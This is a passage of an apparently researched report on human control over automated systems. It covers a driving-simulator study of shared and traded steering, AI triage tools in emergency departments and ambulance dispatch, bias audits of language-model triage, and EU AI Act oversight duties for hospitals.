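The automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded. In every automated drive, that path cut across a motorcyclist, as if the software had failed to detect the motorcycle. The failure was *silent* (no warning sounded), and the car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. Drivers knew that the system might fail, but the motorcyclist appeared at a different point in the traffic each time.

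Each person drove once without automation and eight times with it, four times in each of two modes. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel the automation's push and add to it or resist it. In *traded control*, only one of them steered at a time. The automation stopped steering if the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force (0.2 newton metres), and gradually resumed once the driver's force had stayed below that level for over a second.

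### Turning tracking and tracing into measurements

George and colleagues started from the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had derived from tracking and tracing. They left out the moral operational design domain because it was the same in both modes. For the other three properties, drivers rated five statements from 1 to 10 after each automated drive:

- The vehicle understood my intentions.
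- I understood the vehicle's behaviour.
- We were working together towards the same goal.
- I had sufficient control over the vehicle.
- I felt responsible for the driving task.

The first three statements cover compatible representations and relate mainly to tracking. The statement about control covers ability and authority, and the one about responsibility comes closest to tracing. Drivers also rated safety and trust.

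The researchers then chose behavioural measures that they expected to go with these ratings. Reaction time ran from the start of the automation's swerve to the driver's response. *Conflict* measured how hard the driver and the automation worked against each other:

conflict = −(driver's torque × automation's torque)

Torque is turning force, and left and right have opposite signs. If the driver turns left with 2 newton metres and the automation turns right with 1, the conflict is −(2 × −1) = 2. If both turn left, the result is negative, so they are not in conflict.

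The other measures were the driver's strongest push on the wheel, how often the steering changed direction, how jerkily the car moved, how close in time it came to a collision, how often the driver took over, and how far the car strayed from the automation's path.

### One confirmed prediction out of fifteen

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings. For each statement, they fitted a regression that included all the behavioural measures, the control mode and a separate baseline for each driver, so that people who rate everything highly would not distort the result.

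The table shows the slopes for the predicted links, apparently in rating points per standard deviation of the behavioural measure. The researchers expected negative slopes, except for time to collision and the two links with responsibility. An asterisk marks a slope significant at the 5% level.

| | Sufficient control | Vehicle understood me | I understood vehicle | Working together | Responsible |
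|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.238* | | | | |
| Conflict | | −0.344* | −0.130 | −0.110 | |
| Strongest push | 0.038 | | | −0.080 | |
| Steering reversals | −0.178 | | −0.038 | 0.061 | |
| Jerkiness | −0.148 | | | | |
| Time to collision | 0.033 | | | | |
| Takeovers | | −0.019 | | −0.176 | 0.182 |
| Distance from path | | | | | −0.022 |

Only one prediction held: drivers felt less understood by the vehicle in drives with more conflict (*p* = 0.001). The effect was modest, about a third of a point on a ten-point scale. It is also unclear which came first, since drivers who feel misunderstood may push harder.

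Conflict had no clear link to how well drivers felt they understood the vehicle. The *p*-value of 0.203 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.33 to 0.07, so a moderate effect is still possible. With only 24 drivers, the study could have missed several real links.

The automation followed the same kind of fixed path whoever was driving, so it was not adapting to them. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the steering could make people feel understood even without such adaptation. That is useful for comfort, but it makes feeling understood an unreliable measure of tracking. A triage agent that rarely contradicted its operator might score well on the same statement without responding to any of the operator's reasons.

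### Slower reactions and stronger feelings of control

Drivers who reacted later to the failure reported *more* control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This result is weaker than the one for conflict. Suryana's doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), includes the same study and uses stricter thresholds to allow for the number of tests. The link between conflict and feeling understood met these thresholds, but the link between reaction time and control did not.

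If the link between felt control and slower reactions is real, complacency could explain it, because drivers who feel in control may watch less closely. George and colleagues doubt this, since drivers in shared control felt more in control than those in traded control but also reacted faster. However, the regression holds the control mode constant, so a difference between modes can't rule out complacency within each one. George and colleagues also suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which makes drivers more aware of their own influence. In triage, a physician who takes a patient back from the agent at the last moment might likewise feel more in control than one who caught the error early.

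The ratings can't be used to choose between these explanations, because drivers gave them after the danger had passed. A driver may have felt in control before the swerve, or only afterwards because they had just avoided a crash. Asking drivers to rate their control during some of the drives, before the failure, would help separate the two.

The researchers also looked within each mode for links they had not predicted. In shared control, drives with more conflict received higher ratings for control (0.39), perhaps because pushing against the wheel made drivers notice that they could. But the researchers tested 126 slopes in these analyses. Nine were significant, and about six would be expected by chance if no measure were related to any rating, so the link is worth testing again but is not yet established.

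### Shared and traded control

Drivers rated shared control higher than traded control on most measures. According to Suryana, their ratings were about 1.0 point higher for their own control, 0.9 points higher for understanding the vehicle, and 0.8 points higher for working together with it. In written comments, some drivers liked having constant access to the wheel, while others disliked forces that opposed their intentions and the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover.

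In shared control, drivers reacted faster by 1.33 standard deviations and took over more often by 1.37. Their behaviour seemed to fit the same pattern, but the researchers defined both measures differently in the two modes. In shared control, every new push against the automation counted as a takeover. In traded control, another takeover could count only after the driver had eased off for more than a second. Shared control could therefore produce a higher count even if drivers pushed in the same way. The end point for reaction time also differed, so the definitions may explain part of that gap too.

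Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, and the difference between modes was not significant. The researchers had told drivers that they had to intervene, and George and colleagues worry that people accept responsibility once told it is theirs, even if the system limits their ability to fulfil it. Suryana concludes that recorded behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking, but that researchers can't infer tracing from behaviour alone. Likewise, a hospital can't tell from a log of clicks whether a physician understood the agent well enough to be accountable for it.

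### What a triage version would record

George and colleagues recommend starting with a situation where the operator's reasons and the system's behaviour may conflict, then choosing questions and behavioural measures that fit it. In triage, researchers could use the divided design and give the agent a flaw, such as sending single patients to a lower level of care than equally ill married patients. Participants in the Dutch simulation already opened patient cards and assigned beds on a screen, so the software could record the time of each action.

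*Time from a wrong recommendation to its correction* would be the counterpart of reaction time. It needs splitting in two because a physician may be busy with another patient when the agent makes the mistake. The time before the physician opens the patient's card mainly reflects workload and attention, while the time from opening the card to changing the placement mainly reflects judgement.

Averaging these times would be misleading, because the average would leave out the many errors that physicians never correct. Suppose the agent makes ten wrong placements. One physician corrects two of them, after 20 seconds each, and another corrects eight, after 60 seconds each. The first has the shorter average time but leaves eight patients in the wrong place. A better measure would be the share of errors each physician corrects before the patient is moved.

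People can also work faster without making better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking the work of an AI agent that uses a computer. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

*Patients opened before approval* would show how often physicians opened a patient's card before accepting the agent's placement. If the card contains the only information about a patient, a physician who never opened it could not have checked the placement. Opening the card doesn't prove that the physician checked, since they may not have read it. An unopened card also doesn't prove a lack of control if the physician had deliberately delegated such cases.

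*Allocations reversed* would show when physicians used their authority. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates alongside review times and the reasons for corrections, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. Researchers would need separate correction rates for the agent's correct and incorrect placements, as in the experiments with biased advice.

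These records could also show where checking fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising a programming agent, divides checking and repair into four steps: evaluating the relevant part of the work, producing evidence of a defect, interpreting that evidence and fixing the problem. Participants resolved 27.8% of defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, but those figures alone don't show which step improved. In triage, a physician who never opens the card of a wrongly placed patient may need more time or an alert. One who opens it but doesn't move the patient has either missed the important fact or deferred to the agent. Asking the physician which fact settled the decision would help distinguish these two explanations.

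To connect behaviour with felt control, researchers could replay some cases in which the agent placed a patient wrongly and ask the physicians whether they could have changed the placement. If physicians confidently say yes about patients whose cards they never opened, they feel in control because of a power they didn't use. They may still have had that power, so researchers should also check whether they had time to use it.

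A triage version of the study should include rounds in which the agent makes no mistakes. Every automated drive in the simulator contained a failure, which gave drivers a reason to stay alert. Suryana's interviews with Tesla users suggest that drivers feel less responsible and are less ready to intervene during routine driving, and that both the feeling and the readiness return when they sense danger.

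### What does not carry over from driving

The steering wheel recorded disagreement continuously, including pushes too small to change the car's path much. A triage screen records only separate actions, so if a physician accepts the AI's recommendation of a ward bed, the log can't show whether they agreed completely or nearly chose intensive care. If physicians chose a placement before seeing the AI's recommendation, researchers could count how many levels apart the two are, but this would take extra time.

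Shared control has no clear equivalent in triage. When a driver and the automation steer in different directions, the car can take a path between the two. But if the agent recommends intensive care and the physician wants to send the patient home, a ward bed isn't a sensible compromise just because it lies in the middle. The patient either has an illness that needs intensive care or does not. The drivers' preference for shared control therefore isn't evidence for any of the three triage designs.

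Traded control is closer to the divided design, in which the physician can take patients back. But the automatic return of control would be dangerous in triage, because a physician who takes a patient back and then pauses to think could have the agent take over again a second later.

The effects of a triage decision also take longer to appear. A driver sees the motorcyclist getting closer and knows within seconds whether the correction worked. A patient wrongly sent to the ward may deteriorate the next day, or recover anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened in intensive care. Researchers could therefore measure correction times in a hospital only after experts had reviewed the cases.

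*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) describes an indirect measure of felt control called *intentional binding*, which uses people's reports of the time between an action and its consequence. This measure would be impractical for patient outcomes that come hours or days after the action, and researchers already question whether such measures predict what happens to users.

A rough substitute for time to collision could be the time left before a placement becomes hard to reverse. If porters will move a patient in ten minutes and the physician corrects the placement after two, there are eight minutes to spare. But a placement can become hard to reverse before the transfer, because the agent may give the bed the patient needs to somebody else.

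## AI triage support in working emergency departments

Hospitals and ambulance services already use AI to help rank real patients by urgency, so researchers can study human control in settings where staff are trained and mistakes can harm patients. Most of the tools they have studied follow the advice design, in which software recommends an urgency level and a nurse accepts or changes it.

### From a patient's record to a recommended level

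Most US emergency departments rank patients with the Emergency Severity Index. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, puts its use at 80% to 94% of US hospitals. It has five levels:

- Level 1: the patient needs a physician immediately, for example because they have no pulse.
- Level 2: the situation is high-risk, as with new confusion, severe pain or unstable vital signs.
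- Level 3: the patient is stable but will need at least two "resources", such as blood tests, a scan or fluids through a drip.
- Level 4: the patient will need one resource.
- Level 5: the patient will need none.

Levels 3 to 5 therefore depend mainly on how much work a patient will require, and much less on how dangerous the illness is. Between 50% and 70% of patients are assigned to level 3, where they wait a long time because their course is uncertain, according to ACEP Now's *data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage*. Nurses also tend to err on the side of caution. In the 5.3 million visits Sax and colleagues analysed, staff chose a level that was too urgent in 28.9% and not urgent enough in 3.3%, according to *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*.

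TriageGO is a support tool that moves patients from the crowded middle triage level into the levels above and below it. As Levin and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, it uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems to estimate the probability of three outcomes: critical illness (death in hospital or a need for intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission. If the probability of critical illness or surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. The probability of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and a short explanation of what influenced it.

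The tool and the nurse may therefore be using different standards to assign levels. Suppose a healthy man of 30 arrives with a suspected kidney stone. He needs blood tests and a scan, so the index puts him in level 3. But he will almost certainly go home the same day, so the tool might recommend level 4. If the nurse changes this to level 3, the log records an override, even though each level is correct by the standard used to assign it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would call this a lack of compatible representations.

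### Three US departments before and after

The main results for this tool come from Taylor and colleagues' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025). They studied three emergency departments in one health system in the north-eastern United States, which introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. They compared the 180 days before each introduction with the 180 days after it, a total of 174,648 visits. Counts that Levin and colleagues give show how the levels nurses assigned changed:

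| Level assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. Nurses also got better at identifying patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the study. The most urgent patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. The researchers did not follow patients after they left the department, so we don't know whether faster triage improved their health.

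While the tool was in use, nurses also assigned more older patients to the urgent levels and more younger patients to the less urgent levels, where chest pain became more common. No single nurse decided on this change. The doctors responsible for the department might well approve of it, but they can do so only if somebody adds up the individual decisions and shows them the result.

A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this the tool caused. The six months before and the six months after always fall in different seasons. At the first site, the earlier period included the pandemic winter of 2020–21, and the later one included the following summer and autumn. Visits also rose from 83,404 to 91,244, while the number of patients in levels 1 and 2 hardly changed. If all the additional patients had problems minor enough for nurses to put them in level 4 or 5 without the tool, the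 share in those levels would still have risen to 30.4%. That is an extreme assumption, but it would account for more than half of the rise. Levin and colleagues think the time saved made room for the extra patients, which is also possible.

Admission to intensive care is also a weak measure of success. A patient in level 2 gets a bed and a physician sooner, which may itself make admission more likely. If so, the nurse's decision helps cause the outcome that later appears to confirm it.

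Hospitals also have a financial interest in the new distribution. Revenue rose by $15.4 million between the two periods. Levin and colleagues, whose affiliations include the companies Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer, estimate that the operating margin rose by either $12.6 million or $0.9 million, depending on the method used to calculate costs. A hospital that earns more when patients move through quickly has a reason to want nurses to accept lower levels, even if it never tells them so.

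### What an agreement rate leaves out

The screen asked nurses whether they agreed with each recommendation. Nurses who often agreed generally performed better than the AI alone, while those who seldom agreed always performed worse. Taylor and colleagues point out that the nurses who often agreed may have had better clinical judgement, and so known when to agree. The results therefore don't show that nurses should agree more often.

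A nurse who accepted every recommendation would do exactly as well as the AI. Nurses who did better must have done so in the cases where they disagreed with it, so those cases, rather than the overall rate, are the evidence of their control.

Researchers also can't tell from an agreement rate whether the advice changed anything, because they would need to know what staff would have decided without it. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that made this comparison at two Swedish ambulance dispatch centres. When several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free, a model ranked the patients by risk. The software showed the dispatcher the top-ranked patient in a random half of cases and concealed the ranking in the rest. In both groups, the dispatcher consulted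 the nurses who had taken the calls before choosing a patient.

The trial covered 1,245 such choices. The researchers judged them using an early warning score based on the vital signs that ambulance crews later measured. The crews did not know whether the dispatcher had seen the ranking.

| | Ranking hidden | Ranking shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance went to the model's top-ranked patient | 54.0% | 80.9% |
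| Ambulance went to the patient with the worst score | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

Staff agreed with the model 81% of the time, but they would have made the same choice 54% of the time without seeing its ranking, so the ranking changed about 27 decisions in every 100. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show that staff had handed the decision to the model. The changes produced about six more correct choices per 100. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, so these are hard decisions. The improvement is uncertain because the result only just reached statistical significance, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that it might not have done so with a different random seed for filling in missing measurements.

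Staff could override the model and did so in 19.1% of cases, but their overrides lowered the share of correct choices. Staff chose correctly in 68.3% of cases, and would have done so in 72.2% if they had always followed the model. In the cases where they overrode it, the model's choice must therefore have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

The measure may be unfair to dispatchers because it counts vital signs, and the model favoured patients with breathing difficulties or fever, whose vital signs are often abnormal. A woman in severe pain with a normal pulse and temperature scores as low-risk, yet a dispatcher might reasonably send the ambulance to her first. An override that looks like an error by this measure could therefore be an exercise of moral control, but no one could tell unless the software recorded the dispatcher's reason.

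A coloured marker showed staff whether the model's confidence was high or low, but they followed the model's choice about equally often in both cases. They followed it 81.7% of the time when confidence was high and 80.3% when it was low, although the choice was right 78.5% and 67.4% of the time, respectively. This isn't necessarily careless, since even the low-confidence choices were right more often than staff were when the ranking was hidden. But it suggests that staff weren't treating low confidence as a reason to look again.

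Dispatchers seemed to want the ranking. Spangler and colleagues excluded 350 comparisons that dispatchers followed with another before sending an ambulance, and 200 of those had been assigned to the group with the ranking hidden. Some dispatchers may have tried again in the hope of seeing it.

### Why nurses accept or override

Following an AI tool's advice can be safer for a nurse's career, even when the nurse disagrees with it. When a Massachusetts health system introduced the KATE AI triage tool, experienced nurses worried about its errors and their own liability. Managers worked with the nurses' union to make clear that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool, TechTarget reports. Without that promise, nurses might expect more blame for overriding good advice than for following bad advice.

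The design of the record can create the same imbalance. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found that 10 of 18 studies stressed that clinicians keep ultimate accountability. One system in the review, for ordering scans, had clinicians document their overrides. These records provide useful evidence about clinicians' reasons, but if only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing is quicker, which may matter in a crowded department.

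Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals, all of whom had used the same AI tool for at least three months. Nurses viewed the tool more favourably if they felt they could question or override it without blame, thought it fitted their work, or found its reasons clear. The researchers asked about attitudes and plans to keep using the tool, so the survey doesn't show that nurses who feel safe questioning the tool catch more errors.

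Nurses who feel unsafe in their teams sometimes resist AI rather than defer to it. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and found that 26.8% tended to trust AI too much, 41.0% had balanced trust and 32.2% resisted it. The resistant nurses felt least safe in their teams and had the strongest intention to override. Fatigue from too many alerts was the factor most closely linked to that intention. The survey measured intentions rather than actual overrides, but its results suggest that a high override rate might only reflect alert fatigue.

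For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 nurses in Shanghai, ten of whom had used AI triage. The nurses liked getting quick suggestions and a standard that stays the same whoever is on duty. They were less sure where the tool's role ended and theirs began. One nurse said the problem was not unwillingness to trust AI but that "we do not know what its judgment logic is". The Dutch health professionals, by contrast, had explanations for individual patients and seldom read them. Nurses may want a general understanding of the tool rather than explanations for each patient, and a hospital could teach this before a shift, when there is time to ask questions.

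### Language models and patterns across patients

TriageGO is an older kind of model that predicts specific outcomes. Language models can also read a nurse's notes, but their performance varies widely. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared how nurses and two language models rated about 1,500 children with how physicians rated them. Nurses matched the physicians 53.1% of the time, ChatGPT 4o 76.1% and Grok 3 47.0%. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that nurses who habitually defer to a model could move closer to the physicians' judgement with one product and further from it with another.

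A nurse who judges triage tools by their consistency can also be misled into preferring the less accurate one. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two triage tools built on language models against 10,030 recorded emergency cases. When a case was run repeatedly, the tool with added rules always gave the same level, while the simpler tool gave its most common answer in 85% of runs. Yet the simpler tool chose the recorded level more often (57.5% against 42.8%) and gave too low an urgency less often (13.1% against 29.8%).

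The two tools gave 67.1% and 85.1% of level 1 patients a less urgent level. Nurses would catch many of these errors, since it is obvious when someone isn't breathing. They might have more trouble with sudden neurological symptoms, where the tools chose a level that was not urgent enough in 26.3% and 58.3% of cases.

Small biases are even harder to notice. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reproduce the triage levels recorded at a hospital in Bordeaux. They then changed each patient's sex in the record, but not the clinical details, and compared the levels the model assigned. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male to get a less urgent level. In a US dataset the difference was 2.2 points. The gap was widest at level 3, where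 most patients are.

If a tool rated 20% of men and 22% of equally ill women as low urgency, someone would need to compare about 6,500 men with 6,500 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A nurse who saw 50 patients a shift would need 260 shifts to see that many, and would have to remember every case. The hospital could find the difference far more easily by running each record through the software twice, once as a man and once as a woman, as Guerra-Adames and colleagues did.

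The paper describes the effect as small and stresses that it concerns records, not how nurses behave at the bedside. Changing the patient's sex in the record altered the triage level for 8.4% of the French records and 28.2% of the US ones, but most of these changes cancelled out because they went in opposite directions. For an individual patient, that instability may matter more than the average bias. Training the model on records without any sign of sex removed the gap between men and women. But a triage tool can't always ignore sex, because it is sometimes clinically relevant, such as when a patient might have an ectopic pregnancy.

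Details that seem neutral can also carry a bias. Zhang added statements about topics such as insurance, housing and transport to patient descriptions and asked an older OpenAI model for a triage level. About three quarters of the 32 topics changed its answers. Some topics, such as a recent hospital stay, may be good reasons to change the level. Arrival by ambulance made the model rate patients as more urgent, and white patients were more likely than equally urgent black patients to arrive that way. TriageGO also uses means of arrival, but it was trained on patient outcomes, and arrival by ambulance may help predict who will need admission. A hospital should check whether it predicts admission equally well for each group. Checking one characteristic at a time may not be enough, because *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that differences by sex were largest in certain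 racial groups.

### How far laboratory results carry over

Working nurses know more than the laypeople in the pandemic simulation, and they use a tool for months or years instead of a single round. In Sweden, Spangler and colleagues found no significant change over 46 months in how often staff followed the model. But they estimated that the odds of staff following it fell by about 2% a month, which would more than halve them over the trial. Staff may have slowly lost interest in the model's ranking.

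Real consequences could make nurses check more carefully, or make them more defensive. In the simulation, a placement settled the patient's care, whereas the triage level in an emergency department is the first of many decisions, so a physician can still notice that a patient in level 4 is having a heart attack. However, that patient may be sitting in an area for minor complaints, and the physician may assume the level is an experienced nurse's considered opinion. If the nurse accepted the software's level in a few seconds, the physician is relying on the AI without knowing it.

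Studies of human-AI teams seldom report enough detail to trace how team design changes the control people keep. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 86 papers in full and found that only 20 specified who could see the AI's output. Judging by titles and abstracts, 74 of the papers had seemed to offer direct evidence about people working with AI, but 36 of those did not qualify after a full reading. Of 27 studies of one person using an AI, 14 used the language of teams or collaboration. The researchers chose papers where they expected such confusion to matter, and one coder read most of them, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

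Their objection applies to much of the evidence about triage. In the Dutch experiments, a team is one person and one agent, and the US study compares the levels that individual nurses assigned. These designs can measure a person's reliance on advice, but not whether a department as a whole can catch an AI's mistake, which depends on what nurses and physicians tell each other. A hospital could study this by storing the level the AI recommended, the level the nurse assigned and any later correction together. Showing all three to the physician would reveal when the nurse had overridden the AI, but the recommendation could then influence the physician too.

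## What European law requires of human oversight in triage

Under the European Union's AI Act, a hospital that buys an AI triage tool will have legal duties about who oversees it. The Act, a 2024 regulation, sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. It bans a few uses and applies its strictest remaining rules to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee these systems.

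Suppose a hospital is choosing a tool in December 2026 that recommends urgency levels to its triage nurses.

### Why the tool is high-risk

Point 5(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending out ambulances, police and firefighters, and it ends with "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Examples published by the European Commission remove most of the doubt that triage systems themselves are covered, though the poor grammar also allows the nonsensical reading that only dispatching them is. The examples include a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically, and software that flags urgent calls for a human call-taker. A ranking tool like the one in the Swedish dispatch trial would therefore probably count too.

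A high-risk triage system remains high-risk even if a nurse makes every decision. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base this on the system's purpose, which human involvement can't change. Under this reasoning, oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status and can't remove it. The draft guidelines are not binding.

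The tool may also be a medical device, particularly if it gives clinical guidance about individual patients. Device law puts software in a higher class if a wrong decision could do more harm. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2021-24 Examples for Software Classification of Software as a Medical Device*, software belongs in class III, the highest, if the decisions it informs could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Eglovitch (2026) explains in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* that devices from roughly class IIa upwards need an independent assessor's approval, which makes them high-risk under the AI Act by a second route. A triage tool that qualifies as a device would probably need this approval, since a patient whose heart attack it rates as minor could die waiting.

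A tool that is high-risk by both routes must satisfy both sets of rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). The supplier follows the assessment procedure for devices, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. It sets no separate date for a triage tool that falls into both groups, so a cautious hospital would prepare for the earlier date.

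By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that it can relax some of the AI Act's requirements for devices. It may relax Article 14, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

Suppliers and hospitals must already take measures to support "AI literacy" among the people who use their systems, though they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

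The later duties may never apply to a tool that the hospital buys now. They won't apply to a model first sold before the starting date unless its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the supplier sold the first unit, so a private hospital could buy the same unchanged model in 2029 and still have none of these duties. AI software often changes, which may limit the exemption in practice. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this probably includes many tools for public hospitals.

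Suppliers also have no agreed way to show that their oversight measures are good enough. A supplier that follows a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that the EU has accepted for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers advice on Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*. The law also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26.

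### What the supplier and the hospital must each do

The supplier is mainly responsible for meeting Article 14. It can build oversight measures into the tool, such as a button that reverses a placement, or specify measures for the hospital to carry out, such as a weekly review of accepted recommendations. Before selling the tool, the supplier must also assess whether it complies and register it in an EU database.

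The hospital's main duties under Article 26 are to follow the supplier's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). Before introducing the tool, the hospital must inform the affected staff and their representatives (European Commission, *Article 26*). It must also tell patients that the tool helps to make decisions about them. A public authority must first assess the effects on fundamental rights.

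IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes a common mistake that hospitals may also make, which is to assume that all this is the supplier's job. It advises organisations to keep evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how staff escalate problems.

According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose legally becomes its supplier. A hospital department that routinely asked a general chatbot for urgency levels would therefore take on the supplier's much heavier duties. The chatbot's maker would have to share the model's known failures, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

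### Five things overseers must be able to do

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the supplier to provide the tool in a form that lets overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing the tool must be able to understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for faults. The supplier could show these capacities and limits by reporting the tool's accuracy separately for groups such as patients over 70. The hospital could then test its nurses on a copy of the tool, for example by cutting off the thermometer readings and counting how many feverish patients it ranks too low before somebody notices.

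Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff. A hospital could make the triage nurse responsible for individual patients and a senior physician responsible for patterns across thousands of them, such as small differences between men and women. The July amendment lets hospitals use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when strictly necessary, but does not require them to look for it.

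Overseers must also be able to *remain aware of automation bias*. A training certificate shows that somebody told the nurses about this bias, but it is weak evidence that they remember it during a busy shift and weaker evidence that they resist it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

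This duty would be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is often hard and sometimes impossible. If two patients have equal claims to the last bed, an inspector can't show that a physician was wrong to follow the agent. The hospital could get better evidence by running a simulation with planted errors that have clear correct answers.

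*Interpreting the output correctly* is easier to test. The hospital could show nurses a screen with "12%" beside a patient's name and ask whether this is the chance of dying, of needing intensive care or of being admitted. It could also ask what they would conclude if the number were missing. If many answer wrongly, more training may help, but the supplier should probably change the label.

Overseers must be able to *disregard, override or reverse* the tool's output in any particular situation. Showing that an override button works isn't enough to prove they can, because a nurse may need a manager's permission to use it. The hospital could check how often nurses on a normal shift manage to reverse a decision before it takes effect.

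Finally, they must be able to *intervene or stop the tool*, leaving it in a safe state. Patients keep arriving after a triage tool stops, so stopping it doesn't by itself keep them safe. The hospital could run a drill in which the tool shuts down with 30 simulated patients waiting, then measure how long staff take to give each patient an urgency level and a responsible nurse. Nurses who rarely triage without the tool may be slow at this, and the hospital should find that out before a real failure.

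### Being able to act and acting

All five requirements concern what people are *able* to do. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. The article also does not set a share of errors that people must catch.

Two hospitals could use the same tool, which is wrong about 40 of every 1,000 patients, and nurses at one might correct 30 of those errors while nurses at the other correct two. If both groups have the same training and authority, and a working override button, the hospitals could still produce the same documents for an inspector.

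Article 14 sets a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. Two qualified people must generally confirm each identification separately before anybody acts on it. The article does not require this for triage, and there is a good reason for that, since a compulsory second check would delay urgent patients. A hospital could still require one for a few decisions, such as refusing intensive care.

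The law can also be read more strictly. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the tool "effectively", and says oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health. A regulator could argue that a button is not an effective safeguard if nurses almost never use it when the tool is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) supports a broad view of effectiveness, in which overseers need adequate knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions as well as the power to change the result. An exhausted nurse may have the power and knowledge but be unable to concentrate. But without a standard on oversight, a hospital can't know how much of this a regulator will expect it to prove.

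### How the three team designs would fare

The advice design meets the override requirement most easily, because nothing happens to a patient until the physician decides. Its main weakness is automation bias, which Article 14 mentions particularly in connection with systems that give information or recommendations. Although this design appears the safest, it therefore needs the most evidence about automation bias.

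The divided design could also comply, since the physician can take patients back from the agent. But the right to reverse an output in any particular situation must also cover the patients the agent kept. The physician would need to see those placements in time to change them, but the Dutch health professionals struggled to keep an overview of both lists. A supplier could reasonably have to show that people can find and reverse a bad placement while treating another patient.

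The autonomous design, as the Dutch researchers tested it, would probably fail the oversight requirement because physicians could not reverse a placement. The supplier would find it hard to argue that reversal isn't "appropriate and proportionate" when speed saves lives, because these decisions can deny a patient an intensive care bed.

Adding reversal and stop buttons would make the autonomous design much easier to defend, even if the agent still worked too fast for anyone to follow, because people would be able to intervene whether or not they did. The supplier would presumably also have to show that the agent is safe with every set of values an operator might enter. Data protection law is a further obstacle because it restricts important decisions about people based solely on automated processing.

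### Do oversight rules shift the blame?

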